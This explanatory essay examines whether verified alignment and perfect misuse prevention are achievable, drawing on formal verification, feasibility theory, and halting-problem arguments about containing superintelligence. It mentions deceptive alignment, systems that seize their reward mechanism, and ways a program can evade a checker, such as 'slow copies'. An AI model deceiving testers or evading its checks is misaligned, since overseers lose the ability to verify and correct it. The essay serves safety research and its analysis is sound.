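# Whether strong AI safety guarantees, such as verified alignment and perfect misuse prevention, can be achieved

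## What a strong safety guarantee claims

Most AI safety work tries to make serious harm from AI systems less likely, but some people want to rule it out. A *strong guarantee* is a claim that a stated kind of harm will not happen, or has at most a stated tiny probability, across a stated range of situations, times and adversaries. Two such guarantees come up often. *Verified alignment* means that a proof, or an equally strong certificate, establishes that a system is aligned, so nobody has to infer it from good behaviour in tests. *Perfect misuse prevention* means that nobody can use AI to cause a stated kind of serious harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

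Alignment concerns the system's own behavior. An aligned system does what the people responsible for it intend, in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways alignment can fail. First, developers have to specify a goal, and what they specify tends to differ from what they mean. Second, the system may not learn the goal in training even if it is specified correctly. For example, a system rewarded through human feedback may get the most reward by taking control of the reward mechanism, whatever the humans wanted.

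Misuse occurs when someone asks an AI system for help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, for example, and the system helps. The system may be doing exactly what that user intends, so making AI follow its users' intentions does not prevent misuse. A system that refuses every such request does not fully prevent it either, because the user can turn to another system. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that technical solutions to AI safety in general are not enough unless the world adopts them.

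### Testing and proof

Developers mostly judge their systems by testing them on many inputs and examining the outputs. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for inputs that produce harmful outputs. Testing can reveal many faults, but it is a poor way to show that none remain. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though it had gone through several months of detailed evaluation.

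Formal verification takes another route. An engineer states mathematically what a program must do (the specification) and then proves, from the text of the program, that it does this on every input. A piece of software checks each step of the proof. Sorting is the standard small example. A sorting program f takes a list l and must return the same items in order, which *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) puts in one line:

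$$\forall l:\ f(l) \text{ is a permutation of } l \ \text{ and } \ f(l) \text{ is sorted}$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every". Both halves are necessary, because a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the second half perfectly.

A finite proof can cover infinitely many lists by using the structure of the program. One sorting method takes items one at a time and inserts each into its place among the items already handled. Before the program starts, the handled part is empty and so trivially in order. If the handled part is in order and the program inserts the next item correctly, the handled part is still in order. The whole list is therefore in order at the end, whatever its length. Programmers call the condition that stays true after each step an invariant.

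*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) uses sorting to draw the same contrast, arguing that a sorting algorithm is accepted because of a proof about every admissible input rather than a record of correctly sorted lists. In practice, people have relied on sorting code without such a proof. Tim Peters wrote TimSort for Python in 2002, and it later became the default sorting method in Java and Android too. De Gouw and de Boer write in *ERCIM News* that billions of machines use it. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, keeps their lengths in a small table and merges the stretches. De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues tried to prove the Java version correct but could not, because the code did not maintain the invariant that programmers had used to choose the table's size. In *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (2017), they built an array of 67,108,864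 elements that needs 41 places in a table of 40, and Java's sort crashed on it. Ordinary testing was unlikely to find that array.

Java's maintainers then enlarged the table, relying on a claim in the verification team's first paper that had not been machine-checked. The claim was false, as *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger et al., 2018) showed by constructing an input that needs 50 places when the new table had 49.

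A proof also covers only what its specification states. De Gouw and colleagues proved that their repaired version of the program always stops and never crashes, but they did not prove that it sorts. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI coding agents on writing both programs and machine-checked proofs for 43 software projects, of which the best agent fully solved 27. Some agents avoided a hard algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specification. Their proofs were valid because the specification did not require a particular algorithm.

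Complete proofs of practical sorting code exist. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (2024) verified about 900 lines of Java against an 8-line specification. They proved that the output is sorted and contains the same items as the input, and that the program always stops, throws no uncaught exceptions, alters no memory outside the array and causes no arithmetic overflow. The proof took about four person-months and a million steps, some 4,000 of them done by hand. During the verification, they found that the original program could run forever on an array that repeats a single value many times.

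### The parts of a guarantee

The sorting proof has several parts that people rarely spell out when they say that something is "guaranteed safe". One line holds them all:

$$H \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every } s \in S,\ a \in A:\ \Pr[\,s \text{ violates } \varphi \text{ on some input from } X \text{ during } T\,] \le \varepsilon$$

Here φ (phi) is the property that must hold, and S is the system, or class of systems, that the guarantee covers. X is the range of inputs and T is the time span. A is the set of adversaries who may try to cause a failure, together with the means they have. ε (epsilon) is the highest failure probability the guarantee permits; for an ordinary program, ε = 0 means that no failing input exists. H is the set of assumptions, and the arrow means that the claim to its right is guaranteed only if those assumptions hold.

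The table fills in this form for two claims that engineers have verified and two that people would like to be able to make about AI.

| Part | A verified sorting routine | A verified aircraft controller | "This AI is aligned" | "No one will ever use AI to make a biological weapon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property φ | Sorted, same items, always stops, no crash | No near collision in the air | Does what people intend, without harm; no agreed formal statement | No biological weapon made with AI's help |
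| Systems S | One program | One set of decision rules | One model, perhaps also its updates and copies | Every AI system, present and future |
| Inputs X | Every array of whole numbers up to 2³¹ − 256 entries | Positions and speeds of two aircraft | Anything a person, a document or another program can send | Every request to every system |
| Time T | One run | One encounter, or unlimited | As long as the system is in use | All later time |
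| Adversaries A | Whoever supplies the array | The other aircraft | Users who try to break it, perhaps the system itself | Every person, group and state |
| Permitted failure ε | 0 | 0, or a calculated bound | Usually unstated | 0 |
| Assumptions H | Memory does not run out | Limits on how aircraft move; how pilots respond | A description of people and their surroundings | Lasting facts about law, science and human conduct |

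ACAS X is a system that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Its decision rules fill a large numeric table, and engineers have proposed neural networks as a compact replacement. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) works out every way an encounter can unfold under such a network's advice, and proves that networks modelled on ACAS X are safe as long as the aircraft's movements stay within set bounds. Unsafe encounters can occur when those bounds are loosened. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* identifies the positions from which the advice is safe under a precise set of assumptions, and discusses cases where the real system does not match the theorem.

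Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) point out in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* that earlier analyses assumed severe restrictions on what the approaching aircraft would do. They let it make its own decisions, treated the encounter as a game between the two aircraft, and proved that the defending side has a winning strategy, in some of their models over unlimited time. In the one-line form, they removed an assumption from H and enlarged A. Attempting a proof can also reveal a fault in a neural network, just as it revealed one in TimSort. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives an example in which a network advises the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more and then, unsafely, to descend at the same rate.

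A proof can cover an infinite range, so the missing upper limits in the last two columns don't by themselves rule out a guarantee. The one-line sorting specification covers infinitely many lists, and some of the aircraft proofs cover unlimited time. Such a proof is possible when one fixed rule defines what counts as correct across the whole range and the system treats that range in a regular way.

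The claim "this AI is aligned" covers unlimited inputs and usually an unlimited time span, but nobody has written down what a general-purpose system should do in every conversation and situation it might meet. Using powerful AI also creates new situations. The adversary may also be the system itself, because a system that recognises when it is being tested could behave well only then. Dalrymple and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and think it would be hard to rule out with tests alone.

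The property in the claim about biological weapons is fairly easy to state, but the claim's other parts are very broad. S includes systems that nobody has built yet, A includes everyone alive and everyone born later, and the word "ever" means that T has no end. Even a good proof about one model covers only one member of S. The people in A also have no program text for an engineer to inspect.

### Sound, complete and tractable checkers

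A strong safety guarantee needs a checker, meaning a person or procedure that receives a system and either certifies it as safe or declines to. A checker is *sound* if it never certifies an unsafe system, and *complete* if it certifies every safe one. It is *tractable* if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the system, so that doubling the size multiplies the time by at most a roughly constant factor. If the time grows exponentially, adding a single component can double it, and checking large systems soon becomes infeasible.

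Agarwal illustrates the three terms with a toy system. It has one setting, θ (theta), and takes one input, x, both numbers between 0 and 1. It answers "yes" whenever x is greater than θ. Suppose the system counts as safe if it answers "yes" to at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be 0.05 or less.

A checker that certifies every system is fast and complete, but it is unsound because it passes a system with θ = 0.99, which says yes to only 1% of inputs. A checker that tries only the input x = 0.03, and certifies the system only if the answer is yes, is fast and sound, because a yes means that θ is below 0.03. But it is incomplete because it rejects a system with θ = 0.04, which is safe. A checker that tries every fraction between 0 and 1 would never wrongly certify or reject a system, but it would also never finish.

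Anyone who can open the toy system and read θ has a checker that is sound, complete and quick. Agarwal claims that no checker can combine all three properties for alignment over open-ended inputs. That claim needs arguments beyond the toy example.

Soundness is the most important property, because without it there is no guarantee. A sound checker that rejects many safe systems is still useful as long as it certifies at least one system that people want to use.

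### Absolute, probabilistic and conditional guarantees

An *absolute* guarantee has ε = 0 and nothing in H, so it holds in every possible world. Very little outside pure mathematics meets this standard. The verified sorter does not, because Beckert and colleagues assume, reasonably for their program, that the computer never runs out of memory.

A *probabilistic* guarantee sets ε above zero. Engineers and the public routinely accept such guarantees, if only tacitly. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, according to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade, and people consider bridge safety achievable even though that rate is not zero.

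A *conditional* guarantee depends on a model of the environment, and it can also be probabilistic. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) calculates risk for a collision-avoidance network assuming that the aircraft accelerates against the network's advice 20% of the time, to allow for slow or mistaken pilots. If this happens more often in real flights, the guarantee does not apply.

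Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much a conditional guarantee is worth when the model may be wrong. Suppose a proof shows that a system is safe for n steps relative to a model, and the model is wrong with probability at most q at each step. Then the system is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is one in a thousand and n is a thousand, this lower bound is about 37%, even though the proof is correct.

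Much of the disagreement about strong guarantees comes from people having different kinds in mind. Agarwal argues against certifying alignment over the full range of inputs, but grants that fast, sound methods can certify properties over a bounded range. Dalrymple and colleagues defend guarantees relative to an explicit model of the world. Their definition allows a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as computing power grows. The two papers contradict each other much less than their titles suggest. These limited guarantees do least to support the claim about biological weapons, which concerns human conduct and, as people usually state it, is absolute, with no condition or probability attached. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a guarantee that would hold in every possible world and think it might suit a system's sensors, but they do not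 expect that degree of rigour for social phenomena.

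## How to tell an impossible goal from a difficult one

People who call a safety guarantee impossible may mean, for example, that the goal contradicts itself or that nobody will pay for it. Only the second obstacle can go away, and it could do so as soon as next year if funding becomes available.

### Senses of "impossible"

A goal is *contradictory* if its requirements cannot all be met at once. For example, an assistant cannot obey every instruction from every user and also never help one user hurt another, because it must break one of these rules when a user asks for help hurting another user. Designers can remove this conflict by changing the goal, but not by doing more research.

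Other goals make sense, but mathematics or physics makes them impossible. For example, nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, because no machine can create energy. Similarly, by Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

Some goals require *more computation or evidence than is available*. A device with 300 on-off switches has 2³⁰⁰ settings, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Trying every setting would show whether the device is safe, but no computer could finish. If a system behaves well in tests because it recognises them, more tests of the same kind provide little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. These obstacles block particular methods, and another method may avoid them. A proof that uses the device's structure might cover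 all its settings at once, as the sorting proofs cover infinitely many lists.

A guarantee can also be *too expensive or too late*. Verifying a million lines of code at the pace of the Java sorting proof would take roughly 370 person-years, which a large company could afford but a small one could not. A proof finished ten years after people start relying on a system gives them no assurance during those ten years.

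Finally, an easy goal may still fail because people will not do what it requires. *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility* (Carey, 2025) quotes the philosopher David Estlund's example of dancing like a chicken in front of your boss, which is easy but which you will almost certainly never do. Many goals about misuse are similar, since people need no new technology to refrain from making a biological weapon.

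A goal is *feasible in principle* if logic, mathematics and physical law do not rule it out, even if it would be too expensive, too slow or too unlikely to succeed in practice. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017) similarly distinguishes absolute feasibility from feasibility relative to what people know at the time. In the early twentieth century, space flight was absolutely feasible but relatively infeasible, because physics allowed it but the engineering of the day could not achieve it.

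### Binary and scalar feasibility

Political philosophers face the same problem when they ask whether a just society, say, is a realistic aim. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), proposed two tests. The *binary* test asks whether any hard constraint rules out an agent's bringing about an outcome, and the answer is yes or no. The *scalar* test compares outcomes by how likely an agent is to succeed. Outcome O₁ is more feasible for agent X than outcome O₂ is for agent Y if

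$$\Pr(O_1 \mid X \text{ tries}) > \Pr(O_2 \mid Y \text{ tries})$$

with the soft constraints on each agent taken into account.

Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, distinguishes hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints come from logic, concepts and the laws of nature. Soft constraints include economic, institutional and cultural circumstances, and other people's motives. They make success less likely, but people can overcome them. Both kinds of feasibility can change over time. For example, someone who knows no Portuguese cannot speak it fluently today, but may be able to after some years of study.

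The words "X tries" mean that an agent's own reluctance does not make a goal infeasible. A company that could delay a risky model but does not want to cannot claim that delay is infeasible. Its competitors' reluctance does count, because it is part of the company's circumstances.

The binary test is very lenient. In a later version by Lawford-Smith, an outcome passes if some agent has any chance above zero of bringing it about. A government that tries to prevent every AI-assisted biological attack for all time might succeed by luck, so the goal passes, although it would rank very low on the scalar test. There must also be an agent that can try to achieve the goal. Silva counts companies and states as agents, but not a mere collection of individuals. Humanity is such a collection, so it doesn't count as an agent that could end misuse "if everyone tried", and "everyone" includes the people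 who want to misuse AI.

Wiens (2014), in *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, argues that the split between hard and soft constraints is misleading because money, institutions and motivation also have hard limits, even if nobody can say exactly where they lie. A society has a finite stock of these resources. It can convert some into others or invest some to enlarge the stock, but only in limited ways, and resources used for one goal are unavailable for another. Wiens adds that in ordinary speech people can call something infeasible without meaning that it would break the laws of nature, as when Nigeria's president Goodluck Jonathan said that an African free-trade area was not feasible by 2017.

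Silva replies that any unbreakable limit on money or institutions was a hard constraint all along, and that plenty of softer limits remain. Resources also differ between agents. For example, volunteers need years of campaigning to change American healthcare, while a senator only has to vote. Silva also finds it odd to judge goals only in combination, because then calling one chocolate cake feasible to bake would require checking that you could cook all your other favourite dishes on the same day.

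Silva's reply saves the distinction, but the point about combinations still matters for AI. A company might be able to produce a model with a safety proof or release a competitive model this year, but not both. In Hamlin's term, the two are not *co-feasible*. Someone who calls a guarantee feasible should therefore say what the developer would have to give up for it.

Carey thinks no single definition of feasibility is enough, because people judge feasibility for several purposes, including choosing which options to discuss, comparing them, predicting events and assigning blame. This explains some of the misunderstandings about AI. If a company could stop building a dangerous system but never will, someone assigning blame would call stopping feasible, while someone predicting what will happen would call it infeasible.

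### Three claims that people confuse

Arguments about guaranteed safety often slide between three claims:

- **Universal checking:** one procedure can judge every possible system correctly.
- **Existence:** at least one useful system can be proved safe.
- **Adoption:** everyone will build only systems that have such a proof.

In symbols, universal checking says that there is a checker C such that

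$$\text{for every system } s:\quad C \text{ certifies } s \iff s \text{ is safe}$$

If no checker works for every system, then every checker fails on at least one, either by giving the wrong verdict or by never giving one. That system may be a contrived program that nobody would want to run. Showing that some system can be verified takes only one success. Rice's theorem covers all programs, including sorting programs, but Beckert and colleagues still proved a particular sorter correct, since they did not need a method that works for every program. Engineers can also design a system to be easy to prove things about, and discard any design that their checker cannot handle.

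Rice's theorem leaves open whether some useful AI system can be proved safe, but it doesn't show that one can. Nobody has produced such a proof for a general-purpose AI system, and the reasons may have nothing to do with the theorem. Even a perfect universal checker would not guarantee that a safe and useful system exists, because it might correctly find that every useful system is unsafe.

Proving that a safe design is possible would not show that developers will adopt it, or stop them from building unsafe ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A sponge is perfectly safe, he writes, but making one does not stop another company from building something that destroys the world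 six months later. He expects five other developers to be able to build such a system about two years after the leading one can. He argues that if all the large developers held back, they would only delay the danger unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide.

Yudkowsky concludes that the first developers to align a powerful system would have to use it to stop everyone else from building an unaligned one. He illustrates the power this would take with the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, though he says he does not advocate it. His conclusion assumes that one unaligned system could destroy the world even if aligned systems already existed, and that governments could not keep everyone else from building one. A reader who rejects either premise can think the world would survive even if some developers didn't align their systems. An absolute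 guarantee against misuse, however, requires safeguards on every model, since one attacker with one unguarded model is enough to break it.

Adoption can fail even if nobody wants the harm. Wiens notes that well-meaning parties may refuse to cooperate if the stakes are high and they cannot be sure that the others will do their part. He thinks international economic cooperation broke down this way between the two world wars. Similarly, an AI developer who would gladly pay for a proof may skip it because they cannot be sure that other developers will get one too.

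### In time and on the first critical try

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about alignment, but in *AGI Ruin* he denies that it is impossible. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work. He compares these ideas to a change in neural networks. For decades most researchers used a fragile function called the sigmoid, before they found that a much simpler one, max(x, 0), works better.

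Yudkowsky claims that people will not find such ideas in time. Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing repeatedly and learning from each failure. Developers can still do this with weak AI systems. But at some point they will run a system that could kill everyone, and if that system is unaligned, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky calls this the first critical try. Some problems, such as a system that deliberately deceives its programmers, may not appear until systems are highly capable, so practice on weaker ones may not prepare anyone for them. A deadline makes this harder, because less careful developers will catch up. He thinks either difficulty would be grave by itself.

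Yudkowsky also asks for very little from alignment. He would accept a powerful and useful AGI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment as solved if anyone survives. He explicitly does not require provable alignment, or certainty that an AI will not kill everyone. He thinks almost all the difficulty lies in getting the chance of total extinction noticeably below 100%, and that developers who managed this could get it under 5% with only slightly more effort.

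Yudkowsky's demand for a real chance of survivors is far weaker than any strong guarantee. The permitted failure probability, ε, could be close to 1. Showing that alignment is feasible in principle does not answer him, because he already grants that. A theorem that perfect verification is impossible does not support him either, because a real chance of survivors does not require perfect verification.

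He does not prove either half of his position. The textbook is a thought experiment, and he cannot know what it would contain. The importance of the first critical try depends on how suddenly systems become dangerous. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in 2025. One commenter argued that developers can fail many times and still be fine, as bridge builders learn from a bridge that falls. The commenter also argued that progress has been smooth, and that new models cost too much for any one to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Hubinger replied that he too thinks current models are quite well aligned, but expects the problem to get substantially harder. The two disagree mainly about whether failures in weak systems will teach people enough about strong ones, and good behaviour in today's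 models cannot settle that question.

### Flight, the Moon rocket and perpetual motion

Some people compare alignment with past problems to judge whether it is impossible or only difficult. Flying machines once seemed impossible, and so did steering a rocket to the Moon. The essay *The Control Problem* grants that AGI safety could also prove solvable but very hard, but it lists other problems that had no solution. People worked for centuries on perpetual motion. Others looked for a theory that would explain quantum mechanics by local variables, for a database that stays consistent and available even when parts of its network lose contact, and for a system of axioms that is consistent, complete and decidable. The mathematician David Hilbert spent thirty years seeking secure foundations for mathematics, and by the time he declared "We will know!", Kurt Gödel had already proved his first incompleteness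 theorem.

Hilbert's example is a good reason not to rely on the confidence of a field's founders. It is harder to say whether alignment is impossible or only difficult. Perpetual motion is impossible because an independently supported physical law rules out every design. The pioneers of flight could see that birds fly, and rocket engineers could calculate a path to the Moon before anyone flew it. No known law forbids a very capable AI that does what people intend. But there is no known example of people keeping a far more capable mind in check, and engineers have no established theory for predicting whether a design will work.

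Failure so far is weak evidence that a goal is impossible. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is unsolvable, and that if it is solvable, there is an 80% chance it would stay unsolved for twenty years. Twenty years without a solution would then raise their probability that it is unsolvable from 50% to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4), or about 56%.

Most of the impossible goals in the list also combine several requirements, and dropping one often makes the rest achievable. Databases that give up either constant availability or perfect consistency are in everyday use. There is a consistent, complete and decidable set of axioms for whole numbers with addition alone, but this becomes impossible once multiplication is included. An impossibility result about AI might likewise rule out a very broad guarantee without ruling out a useful narrower one.

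*The Control Problem* makes the stronger claim that self-sustaining AI would necessarily drift towards conditions in which humans cannot live. If that is right, hardly any weaker guarantee would help. But the essay omits its formal reasoning for brevity, so readers cannot check the derivation.

Perfect misuse prevention is a goal about how people behave, so it is more like ending murder than like building an aircraft or a perpetual motion machine. Ending murder would break no law of physics, but no large society has managed it.

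### Who bears the burden of proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist quoted in the essay, wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable in principle. He added that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it. The essay also notes that the funder Open Philanthropy had put tens of millions of dollars into research that assumes a solution exists, and suggests spending a few million on the hypothesis that none does.

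Yampolskiy's remark is a reasonable hedge, but it does not show that the problem is unsolvable. Showing that alignment is impossible in principle requires an argument that covers every possible design, while showing that it is possible requires an example or an argument that one exists. Without either, the question is open. Engineers often find out that something is possible by building it, as the first aeroplane builders did.

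Building a system to find out whether it can be made safe is much less attractive when failure could kill everyone. The decision to build therefore needs a different rule, under which the burden of proof falls on the developer, who creates the risk and usually has the best access to the system. A developer does not meet that burden by saying that nobody has proved alignment impossible.

### Anthropic's difficulty scale

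Anthropic adopted something like this rule early on. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) places the difficulty of making advanced AI safe on a spectrum from very easy to impossible and divides it into three scenarios:

- **Optimistic:** existing methods are already largely sufficient for alignment. The methods it names are training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model's training relies on written principles and less on human ratings. The main remaining risks include deliberate misuse and shifts in power between countries.
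- **Intermediate:** catastrophe is a real possibility, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- **Pessimistic:** safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", so nobody should develop or deploy very advanced AI.

In Anthropic's pessimistic scenario, people cannot control a system broadly more intelligent than themselves or dictate its values. Anthropic describes this as an empirical fact, if true, so the scenario does not rest on a theorem. In that case, the company wrote, its job would be to gather evidence that safety methods cannot prevent a catastrophe and to sound the alarm. It also warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, so it resolved to assume that it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to rule that out.

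Anthropic's website still carried the 2023 text in July 2026, with no note of a revision. Some of its staff have given their own estimates of how hard alignment is since 2023. Hubinger wrote in his 2025 essay that alignment may be about as hard as the Apollo programme, which the evidence so far has not ruled out. He doubted that it is as hard as P versus NP, a famous open question about whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, but thought it could come close. He adapted the essay from an internal document, but the views are his own. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), the alignment researcher Jan Leike says that the field is still working "on easy mode", because current models are not really superhuman. That fits the 2023 warning, because researchers would get good results with today's models whether alignment is easy or very hard.

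### The criteria in use

People use at least eight different criteria to argue about whether a guarantee can be achieved, often without saying which. The table lists each criterion with someone who relies on it.

| Criterion | Who uses it, and how |
|---|---|
| The goal can be stated | *The Control Problem* asks for exact definitions of "control", "general AI" and "stay safe" before anyone argues about solutions |
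| An instance exists | Yampolskiy asks for a proof that the control problem has a solution even in principle |
| It can be found | Hubinger compares the search to the Apollo programme and to P versus NP |
| It can be checked | Agarwal asks whether a checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once |
| It is affordable | Wiens counts a goal as feasible only if the available or attainable resources can cover it |
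| It comes in time | Yudkowsky asks whether developers can succeed before less careful ones catch up |
| It survives non-cooperation | Dalrymple and colleagues argue that technical solutions are not enough unless the world adopts them |
| It lasts | *The Control Problem* applies its safety test to all later versions of a system, over the long term |

If no instance exists, the goal is infeasible in principle and the later criteria do not matter. If nobody can state the goal precisely, it cannot yet be proved possible or impossible. Most of the other criteria are matters of degree, and a guarantee can do well on some and badly on others. For example, a company might find, check and pay for a proof about one model in time, but the proof would not bind a rival that didn't want one, and it might stop applying to the company's own model after further training.

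## Whether any procedure can verify every AI system

No procedure can judge every possible system correctly. The proof goes back to 1936, and several recent arguments that AI safety is mathematically impossible build on it. The theorem is beyond dispute, but those arguments also depend on assumptions about AI systems and about what a guarantee requires.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

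A program that counts from 1 to 10 stops, but one that keeps adding 1 runs forever. The halting problem is to find a procedure that correctly determines, for every program and input, whether the program would eventually stop on that input. Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

Suppose there were one, called D. A program is a piece of text, so one program can take another's text, or even its own, as input. Someone could then use D to write a program G, which takes the text of a program p and does two things:

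1. It uses D to find out whether p stops when p's own text is its input.
2. If D answers "stops", G runs forever. If D answers "runs forever", G stops.

When G is given its own text as input, it runs forever if D outputs that G stops, and it stops if D outputs that G runs forever. D is wrong either way, so D cannot exist.

Running a program can show that it stops, but not that it will run forever, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that safety rules have a similar limit. If a rule forbids some action, a procedure can eventually catch every program that breaks the rule by running it, but no procedure can eventually clear every program that keeps the rule. Some other rules can't be fully checked in either direction. If a program must eventually answer every request, no procedure can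 confirm all the programs that comply, and none can confirm all those that don't.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs do. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, so "never harms anyone" qualifies. Rice's theorem covers only behaviour, so a checker can still decide some properties of a program's text, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long.

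### Containing a superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this to an AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper describes a controller that receives a program R and data D about the state of the world, and lets R run on D only if that would harm nobody. The controller needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always correctly determines whether running R on D would harm humans.

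To show that this procedure cannot exist, they describe a program called HaltHarm. It takes any program T and any input I, and does the following:

1. It runs T on I in isolation, so that nothing T does can affect the outside world.
2. When T has stopped, it does something that harms humans.

HaltHarm reaches the harmful step only if T stops, so

$$\text{HaltHarm harms humans on } (T, I) \iff T \text{ stops on } I$$

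A perfect Harm procedure would correctly determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm humans. Applied to HaltHarm, a program that runs program T on input I and causes harm if and only if T stops, it would determine whether T stops for every T and I. That would solve the halting problem, which no procedure can do, so there is no perfect Harm procedure.

This theorem is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program and that the world may supply any input. They conclude that no single algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case. They acknowledge that approximate methods remain, and that in the best case their error rate could be made arbitrarily small, but not zero. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able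 to control superintelligent machines*, goes far beyond what the theorem proves.

### The argument in premises

Written out in full, the argument against a guarantee needs five premises:

1. A guarantee requires a checker that gives the right verdict on every system.
2. The systems in question can run any program on any input, and act on the result.
3. They have unlimited memory and running time.
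4. Harm is a matter of what a system does, and some systems do harm while others do not.
5. No procedure solves the halting problem.

The halting theorem is proved, and few people would deny that harm depends on behaviour. Critics have attacked each of the other three premises.

### Finite memory and limited time

Real computers have finite memory. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for 2ᵐ steps without new input and does no harm, it must have been in some state twice, so it will repeat the same loop forever and never do harm. A checker could therefore simulate 2ᵐ steps and give a correct verdict, so the halting theorem would not rule out verifying such a machine.

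2ᵐ is enormous for any ordinary computer, and Pérez-Acle proves that no shortcut works on every program. Suppose each program may run for at most T steps, and a checker always gives its verdict much faster than that. Someone can then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text, performs the forbidden action if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "unsafe", so the verdict is wrong either way. Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full time was always right. The other seven, including one that ran each program for half the time, were wrong at every limit.

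*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) gives a similar result for AI agents. It models an agent as a language model that repeatedly sends a program to a computer to run and reads the output. If the agent's memory, the numbers it handles and the running time of its tools are all limited, a checker can decide whether the agent will ever send a program from a checkable list of dangerous ones. But no known method does this quickly for every agent. Removing any one of these limits makes the question undecidable again.

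A time limit also means that the checker judges only what a program does within that limit. Franco and Gershenson describe a "slow copy" of a dangerous program, which wastes a set number of steps before doing what the original does. The copy looks harmless during those steps, but would do the dangerous part if it ran for longer.

Finite memory therefore makes a perfect universal checker feasible in principle, but it does not make one practical.

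### Rejecting what the checker cannot prove safe

A sound checker never approves an unsafe system, but it may reject safe systems that it cannot prove safe. A guarantee therefore does not require a correct verdict on every system.

Pérez-Acle describes a program that nobody has proved safe or unsafe. It goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, but they have not proved the conjecture. A checker that must give a correct verdict on this program would have to settle the conjecture, but one that is allowed to reject safe programs could reject it immediately.

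Some computer systems already run only programs that have been proved safe. The eBPF verifier checks small programs before they are loaded into the core of an operating system, and rejects any it can't prove safe. With *proof-carrying code*, the supplier of a program must include a proof that it is safe, and the receiving computer only has to check the proof.

To be sound, these checkers have to reject some safe programs. Pérez-Acle shows that every sound checker fails to certify infinitely many of them, including one only slightly longer than the checker. This program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof that the program is safe, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the checker could certify the program, the search would succeed and the program would be unsafe. A sound checker therefore never certifies it, so the search never succeeds and the program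 is safe. Franco and Gershenson use a similar argument to construct an AI agent that makes the same harmless request at every step but that a given certification method fails to certify.

Programs like these have no practical use. To find out how often ordinary programs are hard to verify, Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small programming language. Sound methods certified 98.2% of them as never performing the forbidden action. He also drew 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions and set aside those whose behaviour he could not settle. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running each program for 128 steps caught every unsafe one. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical".

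That is only weak evidence about AI. A random program of 24 instructions has little in common with a neural network with billions of parameters, and a capable system trying to get past its checker is the adversarial case. Crude checkers also reject a larger share of safe systems as the systems grow. In another of Pérez-Acle's experiments, a checker accepted a system only if the forbidden action appeared nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9% of the safe systems with three states but 47.3% of those with five.

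The impossibility theorem is only a weak objection to safety guarantees, because the non-zero error rate that Alfonseca and colleagues describe can consist entirely of safe systems that the checker rejects. Such errors harm nobody directly.

### Choosing a system that can be proved safe

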